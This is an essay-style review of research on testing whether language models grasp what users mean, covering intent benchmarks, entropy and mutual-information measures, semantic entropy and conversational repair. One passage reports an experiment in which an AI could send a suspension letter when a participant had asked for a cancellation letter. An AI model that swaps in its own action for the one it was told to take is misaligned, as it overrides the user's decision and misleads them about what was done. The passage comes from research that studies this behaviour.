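Kunievsky and Evans argue that changes in meaning are unlikely to explain the differences between models, since all the models received the same paraphrases. But a model that interprets prompts accurately will respond to a slight change in meaning, while one that answers almost at random won't. Some of the larger models' apparent sensitivity to phrasing may therefore be a correct response to changes in meaning. Choosing the 10 most different paraphrases out of 500 may also have favoured those whose meaning had changed.

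Translation would be especially risky for "forward two days" because a translator may have to choose between a word for "earlier" and a word for "later". The paraphrase would then contain the translator's interpretation instead of the original ambiguity.

### Newer tests with a checkable answer

The Llama models in the study date from 2024 and the Gemma models from 2025. More recent benchmarks cover newer models. Most of these benchmarks can detect swapped intents because they compare the model's output with a recorded intent, though the source of that record differs between benchmarks.

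*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with answers that a program can check. In one, a user buying four bags considers buying two instead, then accepts or rejects the change. The true intent is whatever requirement is still in effect, so the correct price is $150 if the user accepts the change and $300 if not. This tests both of Kunievsky and Evans's conditions, because a rejected change alters only the conversation, while an accepted one also alters the intent.

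Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 92% of the 414 original tasks when a single message contained everything, but only 55% when the user revealed the details over several turns. Accuracy fell to 51% if the user also clarified a requirement without changing it, to 50% if the user accepted a change and to 47% if the user rejected one. The tasks with the change built in were about as easy as the originals when stated in one message, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. New errors often included a requirement the user had rejected or replaced, which suggests that the models had lost track of what the user wanted.

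In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) also represent intents as tasks that software can carry out. They alter a request so that it no longer matches the intent, for example by removing a requirement, then run both versions to check that the alteration has the expected effect on the outcome. Their simulated users can also change their minds without fully saying so, which may leave an assistant that understood the first request with an outdated reading.

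*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) defines the true intent as a set of two to six goals in a planning problem. The model sees some of the goals, along with the plan the person expects it to follow, and has to infer the rest. On problems about scheduling satellites, Qwen3.5-27B identified 74% of the goals but got the complete set right, with nothing added, in only 12% of cases. An average over goals can therefore hide how rarely a model recovers everything the user wanted. A program generated these goals at random, so they are easy to check but may not resemble what people want.

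### Tests that rely on people

Requests from real users are more natural, but researchers have to find out what the users meant. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) start with detailed requests that people sent to a commercial assistant and remove information from them. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points might become "Help me work on this article". They treat the original request as the true intent, so their method misses anything the user wanted but never wrote down. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded with a question to between 1.6% and 10.8% of the vague versions and answered the rest without the missing details.

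Another option is to ask other people what a speaker meant. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question's wording fixed and varies the situation, the reverse of paraphrasing. For example, if a host is sitting beside an open window and a timid guest asks, "Don't you feel cold?", the question is a request to close it. The interpretation that at least four of five annotators chose counts as the true intent. On 400 difficult items, 12 models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%.

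That comparison favours people, because human agreement defined the correct answers and the researchers chose items partly because annotators and models disagreed on them. The result also depends heavily on what counts as the true intent. GPT-4o wrote each situation to convey a particular meaning, and the annotators' consensus matched that meaning on only 27% of the difficult items.

Annotators can also lack the information they need. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators inferred each user's intent from the prompt alone and judged whether it was harmful. Their agreement on harm had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if they had all agreed, they could have been wrong about what a user wanted, because they saw only the prompt.

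These tests can still show what kinds of mistakes models make. In *PILAPS* (2026), which covers humour, irony and other indirect language, 79% of models' errors on the English items the researchers constructed were literal interpretations. In longer dialogues, literal interpretations made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's. Reasoning before answering may not help. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models read "some" and "or" literally, so that "some" could include "all".

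Researchers can avoid guessing what people intend by assigning them a goal. Participants in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) saw a target picture and tried to recreate it with an AI image tool that asked them questions. Their bonus depended on how close the result was to the target. The researchers knew what the participants were trying to make and let them choose their own words, but the participants hadn't chosen the goal.

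Asking people afterwards what they wanted has a different problem, because the AI may have changed what they want. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes an experiment where participants told an AI to send a letter cancelling something, and the AI could substitute a letter that only suspended it. The researchers recorded the instruction, the letter and the participant's final stated intent separately. If they had recorded only the final intent, the AI would have appeared to follow the instruction whenever it sent a suspension letter and the participant had come to accept suspension.

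### Comparing the reading itself

Once a tester has the true intent and the model's statement of it, comparing them is fairly simple. *Bi-Fact* (Caduri, 2025) breaks both into separate facts, then checks which intended facts the model missed and which facts it added. This resembles the two-way comparison of ruled-out states, but works on ordinary sentences. It can detect a trip booked for Tuesday instead of Monday, which a comparison of whole sentences may miss. On pairs of intents from web and phone tasks, it agreed with human judgements with a kappa of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was the best result among the nine methods Caduri compared.

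Most tests use only the model's response, but a model may recognise an intent without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which people shared something they had made, wanting either recognition or criticism. Both kinds of message ended with the same words, and only an earlier clause revealed which the person wanted. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six small open models. At its best, the classifier identified the intent perfectly in all six. Yet one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, gave feedback in 35% of its replies to people who wanted recognition.

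To test whether the model could act on this information, Kwon altered its activations as it replied. Pushing them in a direction associated with wanting recognition raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. A test based on responses alone would have counted the original failures as misunderstandings, although the model had information about the intent that it wasn't using. The direction that worked came from a later layer than the one where the classifier did best, and three of the six models already gave suitable replies most of the time.

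## What do entropy and mutual information computed from a model show?

Testers can compare a model's reading with what the user meant only if someone has recorded the user's intent. Several research groups have calculated entropy or mutual information from a model's text, internal activations or output probabilities, looking for signs of comprehension that don't require such a record. A tester could apply a measure of this kind to any text.

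Like Bai's measure, these leave out the user's intent. They have the same value whichever day a user means by "forward two days", so they can't show that the model misread a particular user. They might still show that a model reads requests well in general, or that a particular request is risky.

### How much of the sentence the model retains

Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, define understanding as the mutual information I(U;E) between a sentence U and its embedding E, the list of numbers that represents the sentence inside the model. They reason that understanding requires a model to extract and preserve the information in its input.

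Embeddings have too many dimensions for a direct calculation, so Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear decoder for each model to recover the sentence's tokens from the embedding. If the decoder recovers a fraction r of the tokens, from a vocabulary of K, Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the average information per token:

average I(token;E) ≥ r log₂(K − 1) − H₂(r)

This formula assumes that all K tokens are equally common, which is far from true of real text. With a vocabulary of 32,000, it would give 15 bits per token for a decoder that recovered every token, even on a text that only repeats one word and so has no entropy. The comparison between models doesn't depend on this assumption, because it uses recovery scores instead of bits.

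Wang and colleagues compared two encoder-only models, RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT, with five decoder-only models. Encoder-only models represent each word using the words before and after it, while decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, use only earlier words. On news articles, token recovery scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.89 for DistilBERT, 0.88 for RoBERTa, 0.82 for OPT, 0.78 for Mistral, 0.77 for Llama 2 and GPT-Neo, and 0.71 for Falcon. The encoder-only models also did best on most of the other texts and scores. In OPT, recovery improved up to the middle layers and then declined, which Wang and colleagues describe as "forgetting" as the model shifts to predicting the next token.

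One objection is that a program that stored each sentence unchanged would get the highest score, because it would preserve all of the information, but would understand nothing. The results support this objection, since recovery from RoBERTa was best at the first layer, where the model had processed the text least, and declined in later layers.

The measure can also favour the less useful of two representations. Suppose users have 16 equally common ways to ask for Monday and 16 to ask for Friday, so the text has 5 bits of entropy. A copy of the text retains all 5 bits, while a representation of only the day retains 1 bit, even though the day is all the assistant needs to know. The "forgetting" in OPT's late layers may therefore be a loss of understanding or the removal of wording that no longer matters.

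Calling these differences mutual information raises a further problem. A model computes the embedding from the sentence by a fixed procedure. If it gives every sentence a different embedding, I(U;E) equals the entropy of the sentences, so all such models have the same mutual information. They differ in how easily a linear decoder can extract the words, which is closer to V-information, the measure that depends on a chosen class of decoders.

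Wang and colleagues' best evidence for their measure is that fine-tuning models to make tokens easier to recover also improved their performance on other tasks. OPT's accuracy at classifying news rose from 71% to 76%. The gains were smaller when the models judged whether two sentences have similar meanings. OPT's correlation with human ratings rose by less than 0.001, from 0.878, and Mistral's rose from 0.891 to 0.909. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training text. Retaining words evidently helps models sort articles by topic, but none of these tasks involves a user whose words leave their intent unclear.

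### Comparing whole sequences with single tokens

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, propose a measure called Information Emergence. They reason that meaning belongs to a sequence as a whole, so a model that captures meaning should reduce uncertainty more for a whole sequence than for its separate tokens. For each layer l of the model, they calculate:

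I(Xₗ;Xₗ₊₁) − average I(Yₗ;Yₗ₊₁)

X is the representation of the last token after the model processes the whole sequence, and Y is the representation of a token processed alone. Both terms compare one layer with the next, so the formula includes neither the user's intent nor the model's response.

The researchers estimated each term by training a neural network to distinguish matching pairs of representations from shuffled ones, using about 300,000 sequences of equal length. Most of their experiments used models with up to 3 billion parameters, but a comparison on arithmetic problems included models with up to 20 billion. In ordinary sentences, the score rose with each token and levelled off at around the sixth. In lists of countries such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia", it rose only when a new country appeared.

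Chen and colleagues interpret this pattern as growing certainty about meaning, but there is a simpler explanation. They built the lists from 25 countries without repeats, so the number of possible lists grows with each entry:

| Countries in the list | Possible lists | Entropy of the list | Reported score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.6 bits | 4.7 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.2 bits | 9.5 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.8 bits | 15.3 |
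| 4 | 303,600 | 18.2 bits | 28.4 |

For the first three countries, the score roughly matches the entropy of the lists the researchers supplied. When they used 15 countries instead of 25, the score for four countries fell from 28.4 to 17.2, which we would expect if the score mostly reflects the number of possible lists.

The last row of the table cannot be a correct estimate, because only the list varies, so no two layers can share more than 18.2 bits of information about it. The reported score for another model, OpenLlama, was 85.6 after the comma that follows the fourth country.

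The score also rose as the model's accuracy fell. With four entries in a list, GPT-2 XL had a score of 26.8 and continued lists of countries correctly 88% of the time. With six entries, the score was 82.5 and accuracy fell to 22%, often because the model repeated countries. Chen and colleagues suggest that large, unstable scores may be a sign of such errors, and that longer lists may lead a model to look for more complex patterns. However, when the lists contained only Asian countries, the model continued the pattern correctly more often with six entries (85%) than with four (15%).

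Word order affects the measure. Shuffling the words of ordinary sentences reduced the whole-sequence term for GPT-2 XL from 17.3 to 11.6 by the seventh token, while the single-token term hardly changed. But a model can respond to word order without identifying what a user meant. Two assistants that processed "forward two days" in the same way would get the same score, even if one then booked the wrong day.

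### Mutual information between a query and a response

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, include the response. They study preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses to the same query. As a measure of how well the model comprehends a response, they use:

I(U;A) = H(A) − H(A|U)

The estimate of H(A) is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the response, computed without showing the model the query. The estimate of H(A|U) is computed the same way, but with the query present.

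The researchers calculated this for 20,000 pairs of responses, half to safe queries and half to unsafe ones, using two models with about 7 billion parameters. For safe queries, the measure tended to be higher for the response people liked less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that poor responses contain common, predictable phrases that are easier for a model to process. For unsafe queries, the measure tended to be higher for the safe response that people preferred.

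This result makes more sense if the measure tracks how much the query narrows down the model's next words, right or wrong, than if it tracks how well the model understood the user. Suppose the response is one word, the name of a day. Without the query, the model gives Monday and Friday a probability of 0.5 each, which is 1 bit of entropy. With the query, it gives Friday 0.9 and Monday 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits. The "comprehension" is 0.53 bits whether the response in the dataset is "Monday" or "Friday", because the calculation uses the model's probabilities at that point and not the word that follows.

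The measure may still be useful for training, whether or not "comprehension" is the right name for it. Models trained on pairs of responses with similar values did better on safety tests than models trained on pairs with very different values. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjust the training to give less weight to the response with the higher value.

Another drawback of entropy over tokens is that it combines uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) examines this in the text that models write while reasoning, where next-token probabilities cover both connecting words such as "wait" and content such as "12". One of the paper's constructed examples compares two positions, and the one with higher total entropy has one-sixteenth as much uncertainty about content. Likewise, if an assistant is equally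 likely to write "Sure, Friday" or "OK, Friday", the entropy is 1 bit, but none of that uncertainty is about the day.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents an influential version, designed to detect confabulations. The paper defines these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may give a different one each time it is asked.

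The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it chooses each token.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over groups.

If p(g|u) is the probability of group g after the words u, the result is:

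semantic entropy = −Σ p(g|u) log₂ p(g|u)

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, a tester can use the share of the ten answers that falls in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Semantic entropy was tested on how well it predicted wrong answers. The main statistic, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral, which are now old.

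Grouping answers requires judging which differences matter. In one of the paper's examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Whether the exact date matters depends on why someone is asking, and setting Abbaschian's threshold τ raises the same problem.

For the calendar assistant, semantic entropy depends on how consistently the assistant chooses a day, not on whether it chooses the right one:

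| Request | User wants | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move it to Friday" | Friday | 10 Friday | 0 bits |
| "Move it to Friday" | Friday | 10 Monday | 0 bits |
| "Move it forward two days" | Monday | 10 Friday | 0 bits |
| "Move it forward two days" | Monday | 5 Monday, 5 Friday | 1 bit |
| "Move it to Friday" | Friday | 5 Monday, 5 Friday | 1 bit |

Ten answers that agree have an entropy of −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if the assistant misread the request every time. A five-five split gives 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. That split reflects real ambiguity if the request was "forward two days", but a fault in the assistant if it was "move it to Friday". Averaged over requests, this entropy is the residual uncertainty in Kunievsky and Evans's test, which they separate from the effects of intent and phrasing.

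Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at questions for which all the sampled answers agreed. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Their alternative uses the model's raw token scores, before conversion into probabilities, and reached an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 on the same questions, which is better than chance but still weak.

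*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did much better, at 0.77 to 0.92. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain, which makes semantic entropy misleadingly low.

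### Separating an ambiguous request from a model's ignorance

High semantic entropy is also hard to interpret, because answers can vary when the question has several meanings or when the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. An assistant should ask the user what they meant in the first case and look up the answer in the second.

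Semantic entropy barely distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones when Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested it in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They used AmbigQA, which includes questions such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia". For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions, and adding information about which questions were ambiguous improved error prediction.

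One way to separate the two is to have a model write several clarified versions of a question and then answer each one. The total entropy of the answers splits into an average within clarifications and a remainder between them. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses a split of this kind, building on earlier work. If C′ is the clarification, it is:

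H(A|u) = H(A|u,C′) + I(A;C′|u)

Suppose the clarifications of "forward two days" are "two days earlier" and "two days later", and the assistant always answers Monday to the former and Friday to the latter. The first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit, which is correct because all the variation comes from ambiguity. Now suppose a user writes "move it to the day of the finance deadline", and the assistant doesn't know the date and guesses Monday or Friday equally often, however the request is worded. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0 bits, which is correct because the variation comes from the assistant's ignorance.

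Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. If each interpretation leads to its own single answer, the between-clarification term equals the entropy of the interpretations, so generating answers adds nothing. If an assistant books Friday whether the clarification says "earlier" or "later", the term falls to zero despite the ambiguity. If it gives different answers to two clarifications with the same meaning, the term rises although the request is clear.

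They therefore measure entropy over interpretations. A model writes clarifications, groups those that mean the same thing, and can also estimate how likely each group is. On three sets of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, their best version identified the ambiguous ones with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. The improvement was largest on requests for database queries and negligible on AmbigQA, where most answers are short facts that correspond closely to interpretations.

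The accuracy is still modest, but entropy over interpretations comes closest to the user's intent of the measures in this group. It is a model's own estimate of how uncertain M remains given the words u, so it can be wrong in the same way as the model's readings. If the model's list of interpretations leaves out "earlier" as a meaning of "forward", only one interpretation remains and the entropy is 0 bits. If the list includes both meanings, the entropy shows that someone should ask the user, but it doesn't show which day the user wants.

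It can also flag ambiguities that don't change the answer. Nahum and colleagues point out that "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They think the distinction could matter later in a conversation. If an assistant only has to answer this question, asking which measurement the user meant would waste the user's time.

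### Why large values are hard to estimate

Several of these measures depend on estimating mutual information between complicated variables, such as sentences and embeddings, from a limited sample. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on any method that uses samples to produce a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that the bound it produces will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

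A sample without repeats reveals little about how many possibilities there are. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 requests and they all differ. This would almost always happen whether there were 148 million equally common requests or infinitely many. A method that is reliable in both cases can't report more than about 27 bits of entropy, which is the entropy of 148 million equally common requests. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it. To certify 100 bits, a tester would need about 90 trillion samples.

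This limit matters little for the meeting request. If the user can only mean Monday or Friday, the mutual information is at most 1 bit, and a few hundred exchanges with known intents would be enough to estimate it well. The limit matters more for measures that use whole sentences or internal representations, which can have far more entropy.

It also helps explain the impossible values for Information Emergence. Chen and colleagues used a method based on MINE, a 2018 estimator that trains a network f to give high scores to matching pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. The estimate is the average of f over matching pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs. A few rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate the second average, so the estimate is too high if the sample leaves them out. McAllester and Stratos show informally that a reliable estimate of this type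 can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples. For 300,000 samples, that limit is 18.2 bits. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a manageable number of samples.

They suggest estimating the two entropies in H(M) − H(M|U) separately and subtracting. The result might be too high or too low, so it isn't a guaranteed upper or lower bound, but this method gave more realistic values in their experiments.

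Researchers can also ask a language model for the probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested this against values derived from people's responses. In one dataset, people gave the first word that came to mind after seeing another, and 94% of those who saw "shove" answered "push". A second dataset recorded which emotions people saw in online comments, and a third recorded whether people thought one sentence followed from another.

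Pointwise mutual information compares how likely a response is after a particular prompt with how common the response is overall. To estimate the first probability, PromptNCE gives the model a short list of possible responses and asks it to divide the probability among them. The list includes "other", so the model can leave some probability for responses that aren't shown. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates had rank correlations with the human values of 0.45 for word associations, 0.27 for emotions and 0.80 for the sentence pairs, where 1 would mean the same order.

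Full pointwise mutual information gave correlations of 0.70, 0.57 and 0.78, about as good as the best of the other prompting methods. The main difficulty with word associations was estimating how common each response was overall. When Woodrow and Piech supplied the true frequencies, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88.

These results are useful when nobody has enough data to count. But a correct ranking doesn't make the values accurate, and averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the errors. When Woodrow and Piech asked for the same word-association probabilities ten times, using a simpler prompt, the model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only about 0.43 with the human data. A model that misestimates how often people use "forward" to mean "later" could make the same mistake every time a tester asks.

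## Does influence on the next turn show that a message was understood?

Each turn in a conversation usually responds to the one before it, so a conversation contains evidence that a single request does not. If a user's message changes what an assistant says next, the assistant has made at least some use of the message. Researchers can measure this influence without knowing what the user meant.

### Semantic transfer entropy

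Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, propose a measure called semantic transfer entropy. It is the amount by which one speaker's turns improve a language model's prediction of the other speaker's next turn. For a user's influence on an assistant, the formula is:

STE(U→A) = E[log₂ p(A | A⁻, U) − log₂ p(A | A⁻)]

Here A is the assistant's next reply, A⁻ is its earlier replies and U is the user's recent messages. If the probabilities are accurate, this quantity equals I(U;A|A⁻). It is therefore close to Bai's I(U;A), except that it excludes whatever the assistant's earlier replies already predict about the next one.

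To calculate it, researchers have a language model predict the reply twice, the first time with access to the whole conversation. The second time, they block attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, from the reply to the user's messages. They don't delete the messages because that would also change how the model represents every later turn. They then divide the difference in how well the model predicts the reply by the reply's length, which gives a figure in bits per token.

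Suppose that without the user's message, the model assigns a probability of ¼ each to Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday as the day in the assistant's reply. With the message, which says "forward two days", it assigns ½ each to Monday and Friday. Whether the assistant then replies "Monday" or "Friday", the user's message has contributed log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, so the measure is the same whether or not the assistant chose the day the user wanted.

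The measure can pick up a misreading if the reply is improbable enough. If the user's message "move it to Friday" lowers the model's probability for "Monday" from 0.25 to 0.05, a reply of "Monday" scores log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = −2.32 bits. But the score is low because the reply is improbable, and a wrong reply can be probable when the request is ambiguous.

### Persuaders and therapists

Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The flow from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, and the flow from listener to persuader averaged 0.05. The second figure is weak evidence that the persuaders failed to understand what they were told, because someone with a prepared pitch can fully understand an objection and still carry on with the pitch.

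The flow was lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such stories are self-contained and so do little to predict what the listener says next, though they may still persuade. They also found no relationship between the flow and whether the listener donated. A listener can understand an appeal and still refuse, so this result doesn't show whether the measure detects understanding.

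The more striking results come from 133 counselling sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for changing. The flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 sessions that experts rated low quality and 0.76 in the 110 they rated high quality. Goodall and colleagues' explanation is that poor therapists make the client's replies predictable by confronting, advising and steering, while good ones follow the client's lead. Based on the reported averages, the flow from client to therapist was about 0.30 in the good sessions and 0.19 in the poor ones, so even good therapists influenced their clients more than their clients influenced them.

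Nobody recorded whether the clients and therapists understood each other, so these results can't show directly that influence and understanding differ. They do show that influence can be higher in worse conversations. A client who answers "yes, I know I should stop" to a lecture may have understood it, but the therapist may still not know why the client hasn't stopped.

A further experiment used 3,000 conversations written by GPT-5-nano, in which each speaker was either flexible or rigid in their thinking. Flexible speakers had more influence on the next turn than rigid ones (0.52 bits per token against 0.46). The listener's flexibility made almost no difference on average. This is a problem for using the measure to test comprehension, because comprehension depends on the listener.

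The size of the figures is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of student essays, Goodall and colleagues compared blocking a passage with deleting it. One estimate of how much a passage helped to predict an essay's claim was 0.84 bits per token with deletion and 6.68 with blocking. They attribute the difference to the longer text that blocking leaves in place, and argue that this can't affect the estimates for conversations because both predictions use the same text. But by their own formulas, the blocked estimates for essays also compare two predictions from the same text, so some of the 1.70 bits may reflect how badly a model predicts when it can't see much of its input.

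Goodall and colleagues use a distinction from Dretske to classify their measure as structural, meaning that it concerns reduced uncertainty and not what a message says about the world. They use the word "semantic" to refer to the language model that supplies the probabilities. They warn that shared background can make two people's turns predict each other without either person influencing the other, and in doubtful cases they prefer the term "directed predictive coupling". They suggest the method could be applied to exchanges between people and AI, but the dialogues they analyzed were between people or written by a model.

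### Relevant responses

*PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) uses pointwise mutual information to measure how engaged a response is with the conversation so far. In the paper's example, someone says that their presentation was a disaster, and the other person replies that traffic was awful. That reply should get a negative score, while one that would fit any conversation, such as "That's interesting", should get about zero.

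They estimate it by training a small neural network to distinguish real responses from mismatched ones. Nine in ten mismatched responses come from anywhere in the collection, and the rest from elsewhere in the same conversation. On 375 English examples, the network's scores agreed with human ratings of relevance better than the scores from the other methods tested.

Relevance is a lower standard than understanding. "Done, it's on Monday" is a relevant reply to "move it forward two days" even if the user wanted Friday. That reply is also unlike the random responses that the network mostly learned to reject.

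Guo and colleagues say that their score rewards active listening and gives a low value to a response that merely copies what came before. But the formula doesn't always give copies a low value. Suppose users send 1,000 different requests equally often and one reply in ten repeats the request word for word. Each request is then 1,000 times as likely to appear in reply to itself as in reply to a randomly chosen request, so the copy scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even though an assistant can produce it without interpreting the request.

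### Signalling without listening

Researchers who train artificial agents to communicate with each other faced a similar problem earlier. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of evidence. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

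Their agents exchanged messages before choosing moves in simple games whose payoffs changed every round. The messages came to predict the sender's next move, with mutual information of 0.20 in the smallest games, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. The researchers then trained agents with every message replaced by a random one before it reached the other agent. These agents' original messages still predicted their own moves, again with mutual information of 0.20.

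The receiver hardly used the messages. In 89% of the smallest games, changing the message had almost no effect on what the receiver did. The apparent signalling was a by-product of the design, in which one neural network chose both the sender's move and its message. When the researchers used separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

Lowe and colleagues recommend detecting listening by changing the message while keeping everything else fixed, then measuring how much the receiver's behaviour changes. Keeping the context fixed matters because averaging over different contexts can hide the message's influence. Suppose a user writes either "same direction as last time" or "the opposite direction", and last time the booking moved earlier as often as it moved later. Across all conversations, the message has no mutual information with the day the assistant books, even if the assistant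 always gets it right and the message therefore completely determines the day within each conversation.

This test is easy to run on an AI, because a tester can replay a conversation with one word changed. If the assistant books Friday whether the user writes "earlier" or "later", that word didn't affect the booking. But the reversed assistant passes this test, and it also meets Kunievsky and Evans's sensitivity condition.

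### How people check that they were understood

In ordinary conversation, evidence of understanding comes from both the next turn and the speaker's reaction to it. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a three-step sequence from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk. A speaker says something, the listener's response shows how they understood it, and the speaker can then correct that understanding. For example, a user might ask an assistant to move a Wednesday meeting forward two days, see that it has chosen Monday, and write "No, I meant Friday."

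The assistant's turn shows how it interpreted the user's message (M̂), and the user's next turn shows whether that interpretation matched what they meant (M). Semantic transfer entropy and PMIScore leave out this comparison, even though the user, who is best placed to make it, is part of the conversation.

Linguists call such corrections repair. A listener can also start a repair by asking about something they didn't catch. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted 2,053 cases of this in 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, or one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners said the equivalent of "Huh?", asked about a particular part ("Who?"), or offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific option they could.

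That rate doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other. It includes words that listeners failed to hear and leaves out misunderstandings they didn't notice. Typed text removes the hearing problem, but an AI can still offer an interpretation, such as "Do you mean Friday?", so that the user can correct a wrong reading before the AI acts on it.

According to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), theories of grounding hold that something becomes common ground only when both parties have enough evidence that they understand and accept it. Language models often don't gather this evidence. For *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label turns in conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. They also produced many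 acknowledgements, such as "I can help you write a story", which sound like understanding but are poor evidence of it, as is the "yes" of Weaver's Mr. X.

Shaikh and colleagues then gave seven models requests that seemed likely to need a clarifying or follow-up question. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the appropriate kind of question about 2% of the time. These models are now old, but the newer ones Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested also rarely asked about missing details.

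A user and an assistant can also lose common ground they have already established. A user might explain early in a conversation that a colleague can't attend on Fridays and later write "let's make it Friday". *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that models rarely point out such conflicts unless told to look for them, and tend to follow the latest message. A measure of influence would rate that message highly, even though the assistant has ignored something the user still cares about. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* investigates another risk, that agents may lose agreements when they summarize past sessions. An assistant could remember that a user likes short meetings but forget their agreement about what "forward" means.

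### Do people correct machines less often?

The evidence on how often people make repairs with AI seems to conflict. Abbaschian cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people made fewer repairs when they knew their partner was artificial. Shaikh and colleagues found repairs in 18% of users' turns with AI assistants, but in only 3% of turns with people playing an assistant. Users rephrased a request in another 5% of turns with AI and 4% of turns with people.

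Both findings can be true, because the number of corrections depends on how often the listener misreads and how willing the speaker is to object. Corti and Gillespie used the same artificial agent throughout, while Shaikh and colleagues compared different assistants doing different tasks, and the human assistants handled fairly simple bookings. Suppose AI assistants misread 30% of messages and users corrected 60% of those misreadings, while human assistants misread 4% and users corrected 75%. Users would then correct the AI in 18% of turns and the humans in 3%, even though they were less willing to correct the AI when it misread them.

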